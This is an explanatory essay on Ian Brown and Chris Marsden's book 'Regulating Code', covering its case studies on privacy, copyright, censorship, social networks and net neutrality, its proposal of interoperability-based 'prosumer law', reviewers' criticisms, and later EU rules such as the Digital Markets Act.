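# "Regulating Code" by Ian Brown and Chris Marsden: Prosumer Law, Co-regulation and Interoperability

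## What is "Regulating Code", and what problem does it address?

*Regulating Code: Good Governance and Better Regulation in the Information Age* is a book about how governments should regulate the Internet. Ian Brown, a computer scientist then at the University of Oxford, wrote it with Christopher Marsden, a lawyer then at the University of Essex. MIT Press published it on 22 March 2013, according to the University of Essex's *Essex and Oxford researchers call for better approach to internet regulation* (2013). Brown and Marsden study five areas of Internet policy (privacy, copyright, censorship, social networks and net neutrality) and end by proposing "prosumer law", regulation that protects users' rights and their freedom to switch between services. A prosumer is a user who produces and shares content as well as consuming it.

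Brown and Marsden use "code" to mean the software, protocols and technical standards that determine what people can do online. Law has trouble keeping up with it. In their introduction, they write that code changes quickly, users adopt it more slowly, contracts and courts adapt more slowly still, and legislation comes last. They therefore want regulators to start early, warning that something neglected at first "can grow until its technique overwhelms the regulator". Adam Thierer reviewed the book for the Technology Liberation Front (2013), a blog hostile to most technology regulation. He accepts their ranking of these speeds but sees slow law as a reason for patience, because he thinks markets usually correct their mistakes faster than officials can.

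Private firms make rules of their own while legislatures wait. Google's terms for AdWords, its advertising service, used to forbid programs that copied data between Google and a third party. An advertiser could buy space on both Google and Microsoft's Bing but could not use a program to move a campaign from one to the other. Google dropped the restriction in January 2013 to settle an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Regulating Code* (2013), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, Brown and Marsden use the episode to show that Google and its competitors "routinely privately regulate each other's code". Such rules also bind users, and Brown and Marsden think governments respond to them badly, either leaving companies free to do as they like with the personal data they host or rushing into schemes like the British prime minister's on-off plan to filter every household's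 internet access.

### Code as regulation

The idea that code is itself a kind of regulation comes from American legal scholarship of the 1990s, above all from Lawrence Lessig. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) wrote that code sets the terms on which people experience life online, such as how easily they can keep something private or how easily somebody can censor them. One of Lessig's examples is proof of identity. A driver's licence shows a police officer the holder's name, sex, age and address, because there is no simpler way to tie the card to the person. With software, a website for adults could accept a certificate that confirms only the visitor's age, or it could demand one that discloses everything on file. Either design keeps children out, but the first protects privacy far better. Programmers choose between them according to their incentives,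 and will not protect privacy unless customers demand it or the law requires it.

Lessig applied the same reasoning to TCP/IP, the Internet's basic protocols, which pass data between networks without identifying what it contains or who really sent it. He thought it dangerous to treat this design as a permanent guarantee of freedom, as many people did, because engineers could add layers that identify users and label content, and businesses were already building them. Cookies were one such addition. On the early Web, as Lessig (2003) recounted in *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law*, a server could not link the visitor at the checkout to the one who had just ordered a book. In 1995 the browser company Netscape solved this by letting a server leave identifying code on the visitor's computer. This made online shopping practical, but it also made tracking easier and reduced privacy without any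 change in the law.

Law can also reinforce code. A digital lock on an e-book reader may stop the device's owner from printing a short passage that copyright law would let them copy. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress prohibited people from circumventing such locks, though it could have protected the owner instead.

Brown and Marsden build on this work. In a review for a law journal, Burri (2014), in *Book Review*, credits them with enriching Lessig's idea by adding that code can and must be regulated to protect certain fundamental rights. That is a fair account, but the addition is partly one of emphasis. Lessig already wanted constitutional values to check what the market produces, just as they check Congress, and a chapter of Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, is even titled "Regulating Code". They differ more over timing and institutions. In 2000 Lessig thought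 it proper to let the market develop first, which fits poorly with Brown and Marsden's warning about neglect. He also argued from the American constitution, whereas Brown and Marsden find earlier legal work on the Internet too centred on the United States. They bring in European law, and with it the practical question of who should regulate code, which Lessig's slogan leaves open.

### Three approaches and their defects

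The book's first chapter, *Mapping the Hard Cases*, compares three approaches to regulation. Self-regulation leaves an industry or community to make and enforce its own rules. Its defenders consider this the most efficient arrangement for a fast-moving industry because the people who understand the technology also write the rules. Brown and Marsden object that technology is never neutral in its social effects, so leaving it to engineers is already a political choice. They also argue that information industries concentrate heavily, partly because of network effects (a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join), and that this concentration weakens the competition that was supposed to discipline firms. Finally, they argue that voters will not let governments ignore a medium that affects every area of life.

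If a company removes someone's material or cuts off their access, there may be no independent body to hear an appeal. Supporters of a stronger state therefore want governments at least to keep statutory powers in reserve, to ensure that private enforcers respect due process and fundamental rights. Brown and Marsden reply that governments have failed online about as often as markets have. Governments censor too much, and they are prone to regulatory capture, in which rules are bent towards the firms they should control. Brown and Marsden consider copyright law a widespread instance of such capture. Established companies lobby for barriers against newcomers, and official consultations seldom include user groups or independent engineers.

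Brown and Marsden prefer multistakeholder co-regulation, which restores a role for the state and includes citizens and technical experts alongside companies. They claim only that it has "the best chance" of repairing both the market failures and the constitutional gaps of self-regulation, and they give reasons for doubt. Nobody elects civil society groups, and it is unclear how well they represent the public or to whom they answer. Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, insisted in 2011 that only governments legitimately represent the will of the people. Multistakeholder meetings have mostly been discussions and have not made law, and Brown and Marsden concede that cynicism about them is at least partly justified.

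Brown and Marsden were harsher when Savirimuthu interviewed them in *Our Digital Futures*, shortly after the book came out. They described a "flying circus" of well-funded industry representatives who travel from one Internet governance meeting to the next and easily capture "lazy" versions of the multistakeholder process. They argued that participation improves regulation only so far as it adds technical expertise and popular legitimacy, and that it never excuses a scheme from human rights law. One of their examples is the lists of blocked websites that child-safety hotlines compile and Internet providers apply. These lists come from a supposedly multistakeholder process, but the public cannot inspect them.

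That example points to a difficulty in the label. "Multistakeholder" describes who takes part in making a rule, while "co-regulation" describes what legal force stands behind it, and a scheme can have either without the other. For example, a government and an industry can co-regulate without involving users, and a forum that includes everybody can have no power. Brown and Marsden want both properties together, but their first chapter does not show that the combination works. They wait until the case studies to examine whether governments that praise multistakeholder processes treat the other participants as real partners.

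### Where co-regulation comes from

Under co-regulation, private bodies largely develop the rules, within a legal framework that the state oversees and can enforce. It falls between state regulation on one side and self-regulation and informal community norms on the other. The term entered common use in Australia in about 1989, according to Marsden's *Internet Co-Regulation* (2011), which the chapter cites. Australian scholars applied it to industry codes of conduct, and later to the Internet. Americans were slow to adopt it because "coregulatory" already referred to the division of powers between the states and the federal government in the United States.

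In the 2003 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission defined co-regulation as an arrangement in which a European law sets objectives and entrusts recognised private parties with achieving them. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, welcomed the agreement for helping to clarify the limits of each kind of regulation in European law. The first draft of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's law on television and video services, used this definition, but amendments during the parliamentary process loosened the wording so that the directive could recognise existing co-regulatory schemes. By the time Brown and Marsden wrote, co-regulation was a familiar instrument of European law, though its boundaries were still in dispute.

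### Layers in place of territory

A co-regulator still needs to know where to intervene. In *Mapping the Hard Cases*, Brown and Marsden reject a political map, with each state governing its own part of the network, because an Internet transaction commonly happens in several jurisdictions at once, perhaps on the same software worldwide. Some scholars had compared the Internet to the high seas or to medieval merchants' trade, where overlapping jurisdictions came to coexist, but a ship is in only one place at a time. Mapping the route that data takes through servers does not solve the problem either, because the network is largely "dumb", meaning that routers forward packets of data without examining them and the intelligence is in the computers and phones at either end. Governments therefore cannot stop packets at the border very effectively, as customs officers stop crates. They could build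 a network that let them, but it would be a different Internet, with much less anonymity.

Brown and Marsden's test case is a lawsuit in Paris. Two anti-racist and Jewish student organisations sued Yahoo! because its American auction site listed Nazi memorabilia, which French criminal law forbids anyone to exhibit for sale. On 22 May 2000 the court ordered the company to keep French users away from the auctions, and it then asked a panel of experts whether this was possible. According to Greenberg's *A Return to Lilliput* (2002), the panel found that Yahoo! could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their IP addresses, the numbers that locate a computer on the network, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked visitors to declare their nationality. Vinton Cerf, a panel member and one of the Internet's designers, dissented, pointing out that users can lie and that the question might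 breach other countries' privacy laws. The judge found 90 per cent sufficient. On 20 November 2000 (Brown and Marsden date the sanctions to 2001) the court gave Yahoo! three months to comply or face a fine of 100,000 francs a day.

A day later another of the experts, Ben Laurie, published an apology online for his part in the report. Brown and Marsden treat this as a retraction of the 70 per cent estimate, and the whole affair as evidence that borders fit the Internet badly. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. They acknowledge that the order was aimed at ordinary users with no skill or motive to disguise their location, and an imperfect filter may be enough for that purpose. Greenberg reports that combining two methods already located users with 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. Yahoo! removed Nazi memorabilia from its site even though it persuaded a Californian court in 2001 that the order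 was unenforceable in the United States. An appeals court later reversed that ruling without settling the free-speech question. The case does support the narrower claim that determined users can get around a territorial rule and that its effects spill over to people in other countries.

Brown and Marsden propose replacing territory with the protocol stack, the set of technical layers through which every message passes. They draw it as an iceberg, with content visible above the water and seven technical layers below, including the applications, the Internet Protocol that carries packets between networks, and the physical links. Security and digital rights management (the locks that control the copying of films, music and books) are concerns across the whole stack. Standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force write many of the rules for the lower layers, but few users ever hear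 of these bodies.

Spam, for example, appears in the top layer, as unwanted content in an inbox, but it flourishes because the layers beneath let senders stay relatively anonymous. A law against spam therefore achieves little for most people unless somebody also filters messages elsewhere in the network. Brown and Marsden compare this with road safety, where nobody can change how people drive without the help of car makers and transport planners. Burri notes that in their case studies, Brown and Marsden ask whether the relevant code sits in a network run by a company like British Telecom, in hardware like Apple's, or in an application like Facebook. A regulator can then identify whose cooperation it needs.

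Powell (2013), in *Book Review*, calls it an "excellent and provocative suggestion" to anchor co-regulation in the function of code and not in national geography. The suggestion deserves that praise as a way of analysing problems, but it does not establish where a regulator's authority comes from. Courts and fines remain national, and Brown and Marsden accept that a state's power to seize servers and other physical assets is central to enforcement, so their approach supplements national jurisdiction without replacing it. They propose that states pool sovereignty and agree on global standards.

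### The tests for a good solution

Brown and Marsden say regulation is usually justified either as protecting human rights, such as free expression or the safety of children, or as promoting economic efficiency, as competition law does. Most earlier work favoured one aim or the other, and they want solutions that satisfy both. Their first chapter therefore sets three tests for a rule. It must be effective, meaning that law or code can enforce it, technically efficient in the engineering sense, and legitimate, with enough transparency and accountability to answer concerns about rights. They judge legitimacy by who took part in making the rule, how the process ran, and whether the outcome respects human rights. They also ask how the code might have developed under different regulation.

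They expect trade-offs among these goals. They do not score the Yahoo! order themselves, but it shows how sharp the trade-offs can be. Checking IP addresses alone would have missed almost a third of French users. Adding a declaration of nationality made the order more effective, but it also added a step for visitors and a new intrusion on their privacy. The process was more legitimate than a secret blocking list because the court sat in public, heard both sides and gave reasons, but the court also told a company in California how to run its servers.

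The tests expose such conflicts without ranking them. The first chapter does not specify how much privacy a regulator can give up to make a rule enforceable before it is too much. Burri identifies a related weakness, which is that the authors treat human rights "as a bulk" although rights often conflict. They did in the Yahoo! case, where the French court was defending the memory of the victims of Nazism and the company was invoking freedom of speech.

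## What do the five case studies show?

Brown and Marsden apply their tests to five "hard cases", each in its own chapter. Burri lays out the plan the chapters share. Brown and Marsden first describe the policy setting: the technology's social effects, the market failures and the rights at stake. They then identify the code and the layer where it operates. Next they examine the "institutional political economy", meaning which organisations shaped the rule and what they stood to gain, and finally the outcome. Throughout, they ask whether governments have moved from "sledgehammer" regulation, which relies on bans and enforcement, to rules that work technically and that people can accept as legitimate. Their evidence on rights comes from design-stage documents and later judgments by human rights bodies and parliamentary committees.

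Brown and Marsden deliberately left out search engines. *Mapping the Hard Cases* explains that the future of search depended on competition cases still under way in Brussels and Washington, and that other scholars had recently covered its problems of representation and fair procedure. The gap is still awkward in a book about information giants, since Google then had almost 90 per cent of the British search market and more than 90 per cent in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Brown and Marsden partly filled it in their article for the Society for Computers and Law. One complaint against Google was that a website could not refuse a particular use of its pages without disappearing from Google's results entirely. They thought a fairly trivial change to Google's code would let sites refuse some uses and still appear in the results.

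### Privacy

When Brown and Marsden wrote, most data protection law governed how companies and governments behaved once they were processing personal data. Privacy by design builds the protection into a system while engineers are developing it, as with Lessig's age certificate. Brown and Marsden think markets supply less privacy than society needs, and Burri reports that they therefore consider more intervention of this kind justified.

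Their comments on "Do Not Track" explain why they would not leave the job to industry. Do Not Track is a browser signal that asks websites not to follow the user around the Web. It works only if websites honour it, so the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets Web standards, tried to negotiate what honouring it would require. Brown and Marsden told Savirimuthu that advertising interests there seemed to be doing all they could to block a standard that matched consumers' expectations. They thought the state might have to step in, as the European Commissioner Neelie Kroes and national data protection authorities were threatening to do. In a post on the book's blog, *The road from Bali to Rio… to Dystopia?*, Marsden (2013) reported that civil society participants had complained of "significant corporate capture" at the W3C.

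The main legal change since then is Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) explains that Article 25 gives whoever controls personal data a qualified duty to design for privacy.

### Copyright

Digital copying costs almost nothing, and people had been copying music and television at home for decades. Rights holders persuaded governments to respond by regulating technology. The European Copyright Directive and the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act gave legal protection to digital locks on computers and media players. Hughes (2014), in *The end of the wild, wild Net*, summarises Brown and Marsden as arguing that legislators regulated "the machine" when they should have addressed how people buy and share works over a global network. Legislators also left too little room for later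 inventions and business models.

Some governments then moved from the device to the network and required Internet providers to police their subscribers. Sanctions ranged from warning letters to slower connections and disconnection. France's "three-strikes" law, known as HADOPI after the agency that administered it, provided for disconnection after repeated warnings. The Constitutional Council found the first version incompatible with the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen. Brown and Marsden welcomed that decision in the interview with Savirimuthu.

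Brown and Marsden include the two laws about digital locks, over which users had little influence, among their examples of regulatory capture. They think policy favoured creators' rights over privacy and free expression, though they also see the public becoming more active. Burri points to their account of the campaigns against the SOPA and PIPA bills in the United States and against ACTA, an international treaty on counterfeiting and copyright, in Europe. Those campaigns could stop a proposal but gave users no part in writing a better one.

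In 2019 the EU extended the approach to platforms. Its directive makes large sites that host user uploads liable for infringing material unless they make best efforts to license it and to block works that rights holders have identified.

### Censorship

Brown and Marsden trace control of online content from the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an American law against online obscenity, to automatic filtering. In 2009 the Chinese government tried to have filtering software called Green Dam installed on new personal computers. Britain's Cleanfeed runs in the internet provider's network and blocks requests for web addresses on a list of pages containing images of child abuse. Internet providers adopted it as self-regulation, using lists that cannot be inspected, a practice Brown and Marsden criticise.

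By the time Brown and Marsden wrote, European governments were moving towards filtering that the state approves and audits. Officials presented it as a way to stop people from seeing illegal material by accident. In *Mapping the Hard Cases*, they describe how the targets widened from child abuse images to hate speech, then extreme speech and finally copyright infringement. They conclude that this arrangement presents "significant new challenges to freedom of expression". Filters were also of little use against determined publishers. Hughes cites Brown and Marsden's account of WikiLeaks, in which the US government failed to stop the online distribution of more than 250,000 classified documents.

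This case is uncomfortable for advocates of co-regulation, because state-audited filtering is itself co-regulation. Brown and Marsden can answer that this filtering lacks the public participation and respect for rights that they require, but then the merit of their proposal depends mostly on those safeguards.

The business ethics scholar Kirsten Martin makes a different objection in a 2014 review for *Business Ethics Quarterly*. Martin thinks Brown and Marsden go too far in likening companies' control of what users post to government censorship, since only the state can lawfully coerce people. The distinction matters less for Cleanfeed, where customers cannot easily tell whether a company or a government is responsible for a blocked page.

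The Online Safety Act 2023 now governs much of this field in Britain. It requires platforms to deal with illegal content and lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine those that do not.

### Social networks

Facebook had more than a billion users by 2012 and raised concerns about privacy, copyright and child protection. Regulators had begun to treat social networks as a distinct subject of regulation. The relevant code is in the application layer, where the company writes the privacy settings and defaults. Burri reports that Brown and Marsden find that companies disclose too little about their policies and that users have difficulty leaving. Users' own efforts to regulate these sites are not very effective when the company can earn more from advertisers by weakening privacy.

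About half of Facebook's users were in Europe, which then had 27 national data protection regulators. Facebook had its European base in Ireland and so answered chiefly to the Irish one. In 2006 the Irish government had moved that office from Dublin to the small town of Portarlington, and Brown and Marsden say that it lost its expert staff as a result. German officials made more noise, but it was the Irish regulator that audited Facebook and insisted on changes on at least nine counts. (Brown and Marsden date the audit to spring 2012, though the regulator published its first report in December 2011.)

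American authorities were tougher. By 2012 both Google and Facebook had settled complaints by accepting 20 years of privacy audits from the Federal Trade Commission. Google also paid $22.5 million over cookies that tracked people using Apple's Safari browser, and Facebook settled a class action for $20 million, much of which Brown and Marsden expected to go to privacy advocacy and education groups. They concluded that the United States in practice already had regulation specific to social networks, while Europeans "wring their hands on the sidelines". Their conclusion usefully corrects the idea that only Europe regulates. However, the figures measure how actively the authorities pursued the companies, and they don't show that users gained privacy. Hughes reads the chapter as a verdict that both American and European authorities had failed to balance users' interests against companies'. Brown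 and Marsden's preferred remedy is interoperability, which would make it easier for users to leave a company's service.

Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Commission itself supervises the largest social networks on matters such as illegal content and advertising, but Ireland's regulator still leads on data protection for companies based there.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that Internet providers should not favour or obstruct traffic because of its content or source. The Internet's original "dumb" design made this easy, but providers were adding equipment that could inspect, filter and prioritise packets, partly for security. Brown and Marsden call these more capable networks "smart pipes". The same equipment that can detect an attack or a copyrighted film can also slow a competitor's video service.

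Some traffic management is hard to avoid. On his blog for the book, Marsden quotes a 2013 report by BITAG, an American technical advisory group, which explains that operators plan new capacity months or years ahead, so they cannot use it to relieve congestion as it happens. It is difficult for a regulator to tell whether a provider is keeping its network running or protecting its own business, and doing so requires technical knowledge.

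Telecoms companies also knew their regulators well. In *Mapping the Hard Cases*, Brown and Marsden say that this field has "advanced examples of regulatory capture", especially in the older parts of telecoms regulation. Standards bodies made some of the decisions, national and European regulators made others, and companies in the same industry had conflicting interests. There was often no firm rule to evaluate, because governments had failed to pass or enforce one. Brown and Marsden warn against letting inspection technology develop without oversight of its effects on privacy and expression, and they want regulators to keep improving their research and technical training. In February 2013 they wrote that net neutrality, censorship and copyright reform had not progressed since the year before.

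The EU restricted selective blocking and slowing of internet traffic in a 2015 regulation. In the United States, by contrast, regulators adopted national rules against these practices, repealed them and adopted them again before a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

### The comparison in chapter 8

Brown and Marsden compare the cases in their eighth chapter and find that users' rights came second to corporate and security interests. In some cases regulators concentrated on economic questions, and no agency was responsible for defending fundamental rights. In others they were slow to realise what a new technology meant for those rights. They argue that in every case more attention to users' rights, interoperability and open standards would have made regulation more transparent and better for the public. Brown and Marsden want civil society to take part before anybody designs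 a technology of control, not only after governments and companies have settled on one.

In the five case studies, Brown and Marsden blame engineers as well as officials. According to Martin's summary of the chapter, designers did not learn enough from how people adopted their systems, and lawyers, economists and policy makers did not talk enough to engineers. Brown and Marsden recommend "nudges and tweaks to coders, users, and companies", along with market incentives, technical standards and the government's power as a buyer of software.

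Brown and Marsden also observe that a state often needs intermediaries to enforce its rules on a large scale. This connects three of the cases more closely than the separate chapters suggest. Governments asked the same Internet providers to block illegal pages and act against file-sharers, while advocates of net neutrality asked them not to interfere with traffic. A government that wants this blocking and copyright enforcement has a reason to tolerate the inspection equipment that threatens net neutrality.

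### Can five cases support the conclusion?

The choice of cases limits what the case studies can prove. Brown and Marsden say, in a passage that Martin quotes, that the cases are examples of "where self-regulation has had a limited effect in producing key public goods". Marsden's post likewise describes hard cases as those with no current regulatory settlement. Cases selected because self-regulation has disappointed can show how it fails but not how often. The book also mentions a success. Engineers developed the Internet's open protocols largely without government direction, and Brown and Marsden credit that openness with making the public Internet possible. A sixth case study on those protocols would have made the comparison fairer.

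The argument is also partly circular. Martin lists the criteria by which Brown and Marsden judge outcomes: transparency, enforcement, efficiency and "interoperability as a solution". A case with little interoperability therefore scores badly, so the finding that more of it would have helped is less independent than it looks. Martin also asks what it means for an Internet technology to be "working", and notes that Brown and Marsden acknowledge that the Internet was once judged by its ability to survive a nuclear war, a standard nobody now applies.

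Some of the cases also fit Thierer's rival explanation, which is that capture grows with the amount of law governing an industry, so the remedy is less regulation. Copyright and censorship support this view at least as well as they support Brown and Marsden's, since governments wrote or encouraged the rules that harmed users. Privacy and social networks count against it, because companies weakened users' protection without the help of a law. Together, the five cases are good evidence that users lose out when nobody represents them, whether a company or a state makes the rules. They are much weaker evidence that earlier participation would have changed the result, because users did not take part early and with real power in any of them.

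Reviewers found other weaknesses. Burri objects that some twenty pages per case is too few for such complex subjects, and that the resulting narratives are stylised and may miss counterarguments. Powell regrets the lack of a theoretical frame and notes that the five cases differ in kind, since privacy, for example, is a social construct and copyright a legal one. This makes any pattern across the cases harder to interpret. Martin finds a similar problem within one chapter, where behavioural advertising, privacy by design and the Internet of Things appear as parallel headings although the first is a problem, the second a solution and the third a technology.

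Hughes thinks parts of the chapter on social networks belong with privacy. The Irish audit supports this, since it was an exercise in data protection, and the overlap means the book has fewer than five independent cases. Hughes also wanted more on countries outside Europe and the United States, particularly Brazil, Russia, India and China, where many of the next billion Internet users would live. Brown and Marsden discuss Chinese filtering, but their conclusions about regulators rest on two legal systems with independent courts and organised civil society groups.

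Thierer, who rejects Brown and Marsden's politics, nevertheless considers the case studies the book's main strength, well ahead of its argument for prosumer law. In Thierer's view, only one other book he had reviewed in recent years, Milton Mueller's *Networks and States* (2010), had case studies as good on such diverse issues. Thierer admires the detailed accounts of who influenced each policy. This praise is compatible with most of the criticism, because a reader can rely on those accounts while doubting that they justify more regulation.

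## What is prosumer law, and how well does it withstand criticism?

Brown and Marsden draw their proposal for prosumer law from their case studies. Its main instrument is a duty on dominant networks to interoperate with competitors' services. Competition authorities would impose this duty ex ante, before anyone has proved that a company broke the law. The older route is essential facilities law, under which a court can order a monopolist to share something its rivals cannot do without. In a passage that Thierer quotes, Brown and Marsden call it "a very poor substitute" for prosumer law. A rival relying on essential facilities law has to bring a case and win, and may have lost its customers by then.

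The duty could take several forms. Must-carry rules would oblige a network to carry other companies' content, as cable operators in some countries must carry certain television channels. Disclosure rules would make a company publish its application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which outside programs exchange data with its own. Interconnection rules would go further and let people on different networks communicate directly. American regulators set one precedent in 2001, when they approved the merger of AOL and Time Warner on condition that AOL open its instant messenger to competitors before adding advanced services such as video. The precedent is awkward because the regulators lifted the condition in 2003, and AOL's messenger later lost its users to newer services anyway.

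Governments would also use their buying power. If public bodies buy only software that follows open standards, suppliers have a reason to support those standards even if no regulator orders them to. In their article for the Society for Computers and Law, Brown and Marsden praised the British government for adopting such a policy in November 2012, though they expected it to be hard to implement. The last part of the proposal is early participation by user groups, which they recommend after comparing the case studies.

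### Changing code at Google and Facebook

The same article applies prosumer law to two companies. Complainants in the competition cases against Google said that it favoured its own products in search results. Brown and Marsden wanted regulators to make Google rank results neutrally. They preferred "simple code-based solutions" like this to fines of billions of euros or to breaking companies up, which the legal scholar Tim Wu had proposed. They argued that people enjoy Google's products and would trust the company more if they could see that its results were unbiased. But its directors have a duty to maximise returns, so regulators would have to require neutral ranking.

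Facebook gave Brown and Marsden a plainer case for regulation. In January 2013 the Russian search company Yandex launched a social search app, and Facebook blocked it within three hours. Facebook also stopped two other apps, Vine and Voxer, from using its "Find Friends" feature. Brown and Marsden compared this with telecoms companies that block rival services in breach of net neutrality, and they thought regulators should require Facebook to permit interoperability.

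Later evidence partly supports Brown and Marsden's faith in small changes to code. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest platforms, requires Apple to let iPhone users install app stores other than its own. According to a European Commission staff document of April 2026, one developer found that 65 per cent of users gave up while trying to install its store, and that this fell to 25 per cent after Apple changed the process in July 2025. However, Apple made the change while the Commission was investigating it and had already issued preliminary findings against it. The Commission has also fined both Apple and Meta under the same law. Regulators may therefore need to threaten large fines to get code changes, which Brown and Marsden wanted as an alternative to fines.

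### Why data portability is not enough

Data portability lets a user take a copy of their data to another service. Brown and Marsden supported stronger data protection rules but argued that the "theoretical possibility to move data" would not make switching practical unless the services could also communicate.

Suppose, for example, that Maya has 200 contacts, 190 on the dominant social network and ten on a smaller rival with better privacy. She wants to move to the rival. With portability alone, she can take her photographs, her old posts and perhaps a list of names, but she loses contact with the other 190 people unless they also move or open second accounts, and each of them faces the same problem. With interoperability, she can reach all 200 from the rival, so she can choose between the networks on privacy or features.

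The example assumes that everything Maya does with her contacts would work across both networks. If the duty covers only private messages, she still loses shared albums, events and group discussions. Portability is also useful in other ways. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission counts more than 40 companies, mostly small or medium-sized, that have adopted new portability tools under the Digital Markets Act and used the data to launch services. But Brown and Marsden are right that portability would not help Maya keep her 190 contacts.

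### Does an interoperability mandate help or harm competition?

Thierer thinks Brown and Marsden treat interoperability as an almost unqualified good. He argues that nobody can determine the optimal level in advance, because companies discover what works by experimenting with different standards and degrees of openness, and a mandate cuts that experimentation short. Closed systems have produced some of the most exciting recent products, such as the iPhone and video games, while open services have thrived alongside them.

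He also warns that a mandate can protect the company it was meant to restrain. His example is the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, in which AT&T agreed to let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines. In Thierer's account, the deal helped AT&T gain more control of the industry, because interconnection encourages everyone to gather on one platform when they might have built an alternative. Something similar could happen in Maya's case. Some of her 190 contacts might have kept a second account with the rival to reach the ten people there. Once the networks interoperate, they can close that account, and the rival loses customers it might eventually have won.

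The Kingsbury history is less clear-cut than Thierer suggests. The commitment settled the government's complaints against AT&T, and Congress helped the company again in 1921 by exempting approved telephone mergers from antitrust law. This history is reasonable evidence that an incumbent can do well under a narrow mandate, but it does not show that the same is true of a broader one.

Thierer recommends patience instead, because these markets change quickly. In 2007 Nokia and Motorola made most of the best-selling phones, and the iPhone and Android had not yet arrived. Six years later the market was unrecognisable, and Apple, a newcomer, had taken much of the power that analysts had expected telecoms operators to keep. Social networking was only about a decade old, and its whole first generation of companies had already fallen behind.

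Brown and Marsden concede part of this. Citing *Interop*, a book by John Palfrey and Urs Gasser, they write that mandated interoperability is "neither necessary in all cases nor necessarily desirable". They would also impose it only on dominant companies, which leaves smaller ones free to experiment. But the concession is brief, and Thierer complains that they spend too little time on the possible harms. Burri, who is much more sympathetic to the book, makes a similar complaint. Burri argues that interoperability contributes to innovation only in some circumstances, and that in others it may impede "innovative leaps" and distort the market at consumers' expense. For example, a network that has to keep a shared interface stable may be slower to add a feature that its competitors cannot yet handle. Burri cites Thierer on optimal interoperability, so the two reviews are not fully independent.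 This is a real gap in the proposal, since a regulator needs to know when not to mandate interoperability.

### Capture and conflicting rights

Thierer's other main criticism is that Brown and Marsden raise the problem of regulatory capture only to dismiss it. He thinks they rely on better officials, or on multistakeholder processes, to resist the pressures that corrupted earlier communications regulation. He also thinks that even honest officials lack the knowledge to steer a fast-moving market.

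The charge of dismissal is too strong. In *Mapping the Hard Cases*, Brown and Marsden call the potential for capture "an essential insight that we use throughout our analysis", and their case studies do use it. They do reject part of the theory behind Thierer's argument. Public choice theory explains politics by assuming that officials and voters pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. Like the economist Douglass North, Brown and Marsden find this too narrow, because institutions and informal norms also shape what governments do. They add that governments competing to attract companies that can relocate may remove protections for people who cannot. Less regulation can therefore serve special interests too.

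Brown and Marsden are less convincing on how to prevent regulatory capture. They told Savirimuthu that "lighter-touch" tools from competition and consumer law would protect individuals while avoiding capture, but interoperability rules are full of technical detail, which the dominant company usually knows best. If it cannot defeat a rule, it can still try to shape the specification. Competitors also have reasons to lobby for access that suits their own products.

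Burri's objection that Brown and Marsden treat human rights as one block also applies to interoperability. When Maya moves, her contacts' messages, and perhaps their names and photographs, go to a company they never chose. Her freedom to leave conflicts with their privacy. Regulators could ask each contact for consent, which protects privacy but makes the networks less interoperable, or connect everybody automatically, which does the reverse. Prosumer law, like the tests in the book's first chapter, does not rank privacy and interoperability. Powell similarly finds that the book does not sustain its strong claims about human rights throughout, so some descriptive passages lack analytic force.

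### Have multistakeholder bodies given users power?

One test of whether user participation works, discussed in Brown and Marsden's own first chapter, is the Internet Governance Forum. The Forum grew out of a United Nations summit and has brought governments, companies, engineers and civil society together every year since 2006. When they wrote, it had no formal membership and no enforcement power. Its "dynamic coalitions" published opinions that carried some political weight because so many groups took part, and governments sent senior representatives. But civil society had so little influence over the outcomes that many academics doubted the Forum's impact.

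ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has real power because it coordinates the domain name system, which ensures that every Internet address is unique. The US government created it as a private corporation, and Brown and Marsden classify it as co-regulatory. In 2000 ICANN let users elect five of its directors online, but it soon abandoned the elections. It also built an elaborate consultation system, though Brown and Marsden report that much of the debate reinforced the view that civil society came second to governments, particularly the US government. The US gave up its contractual oversight of ICANN in 2016, after the book came out.

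Users could take part in the Forum, but it made no decisions, and they had little say in ICANN's binding ones. Neither is a good model for what Brown and Marsden want, and they acknowledge that supporters of multistakeholder processes are often the most disappointed with them. Burri finds that such participation has produced limited results and faces growing criticism over its legitimacy, accountability and sustainability. Powell wishes the book had explained where, and how far, these processes affect the relationship between code and regulation. Thierer doubts that the process is bottom-up, describing it as government setting the table, inviting the guests and nudging them towards a policy.

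Consulting more people also takes time. Burri notes that it must not sacrifice the benefits of making standards quickly, and calls this "admittedly not straightforward". Brown and Marsden themselves warn about slow regulation, so they need participation to be early, powerful and fast, but none of their examples meets all three conditions.

### The Digital Markets Act

The interoperability half of prosumer law has fared better. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers", which then have six months to comply with a set of duties and prohibitions. By April 2026 it had designated seven companies, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta, for 23 services. In its review of the law, the Commission argues that case-by-case competition enforcement would have cost more and taken significantly longer. This is close to Brown and Marsden's reasoning,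 though the Commission was assessing its own work.

Article 7 is the provision closest to Brown and Marsden's proposal. It requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to connect, free of charge, with any competitor in the EU that makes a reasonable request. According to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, the gatekeeper must publish its technical specifications and general terms in a "reference offer" and fulfil a request within three months. Only Meta has had to do this, for WhatsApp and Messenger. WhatsApp had to support messages between two people from March 2024 and group chats from September 2025, and it must support voice and video calls by September 2027.

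The resemblance does not prove that the book influenced the law. The Commission traces its proposal to encouragement from the European Parliament and the Council and to the conclusions of an expert group. But Brown did join the campaign, writing *Interoperability for competition regulation* to help civil society and parliamentary groups form positions on the proposed Act. A former member of the European Parliament told the competition law blog Competition Wave (2026) about tabling an amendment to require interoperability for both messaging and social networks. The messaging part became Article 7 during the negotiations.

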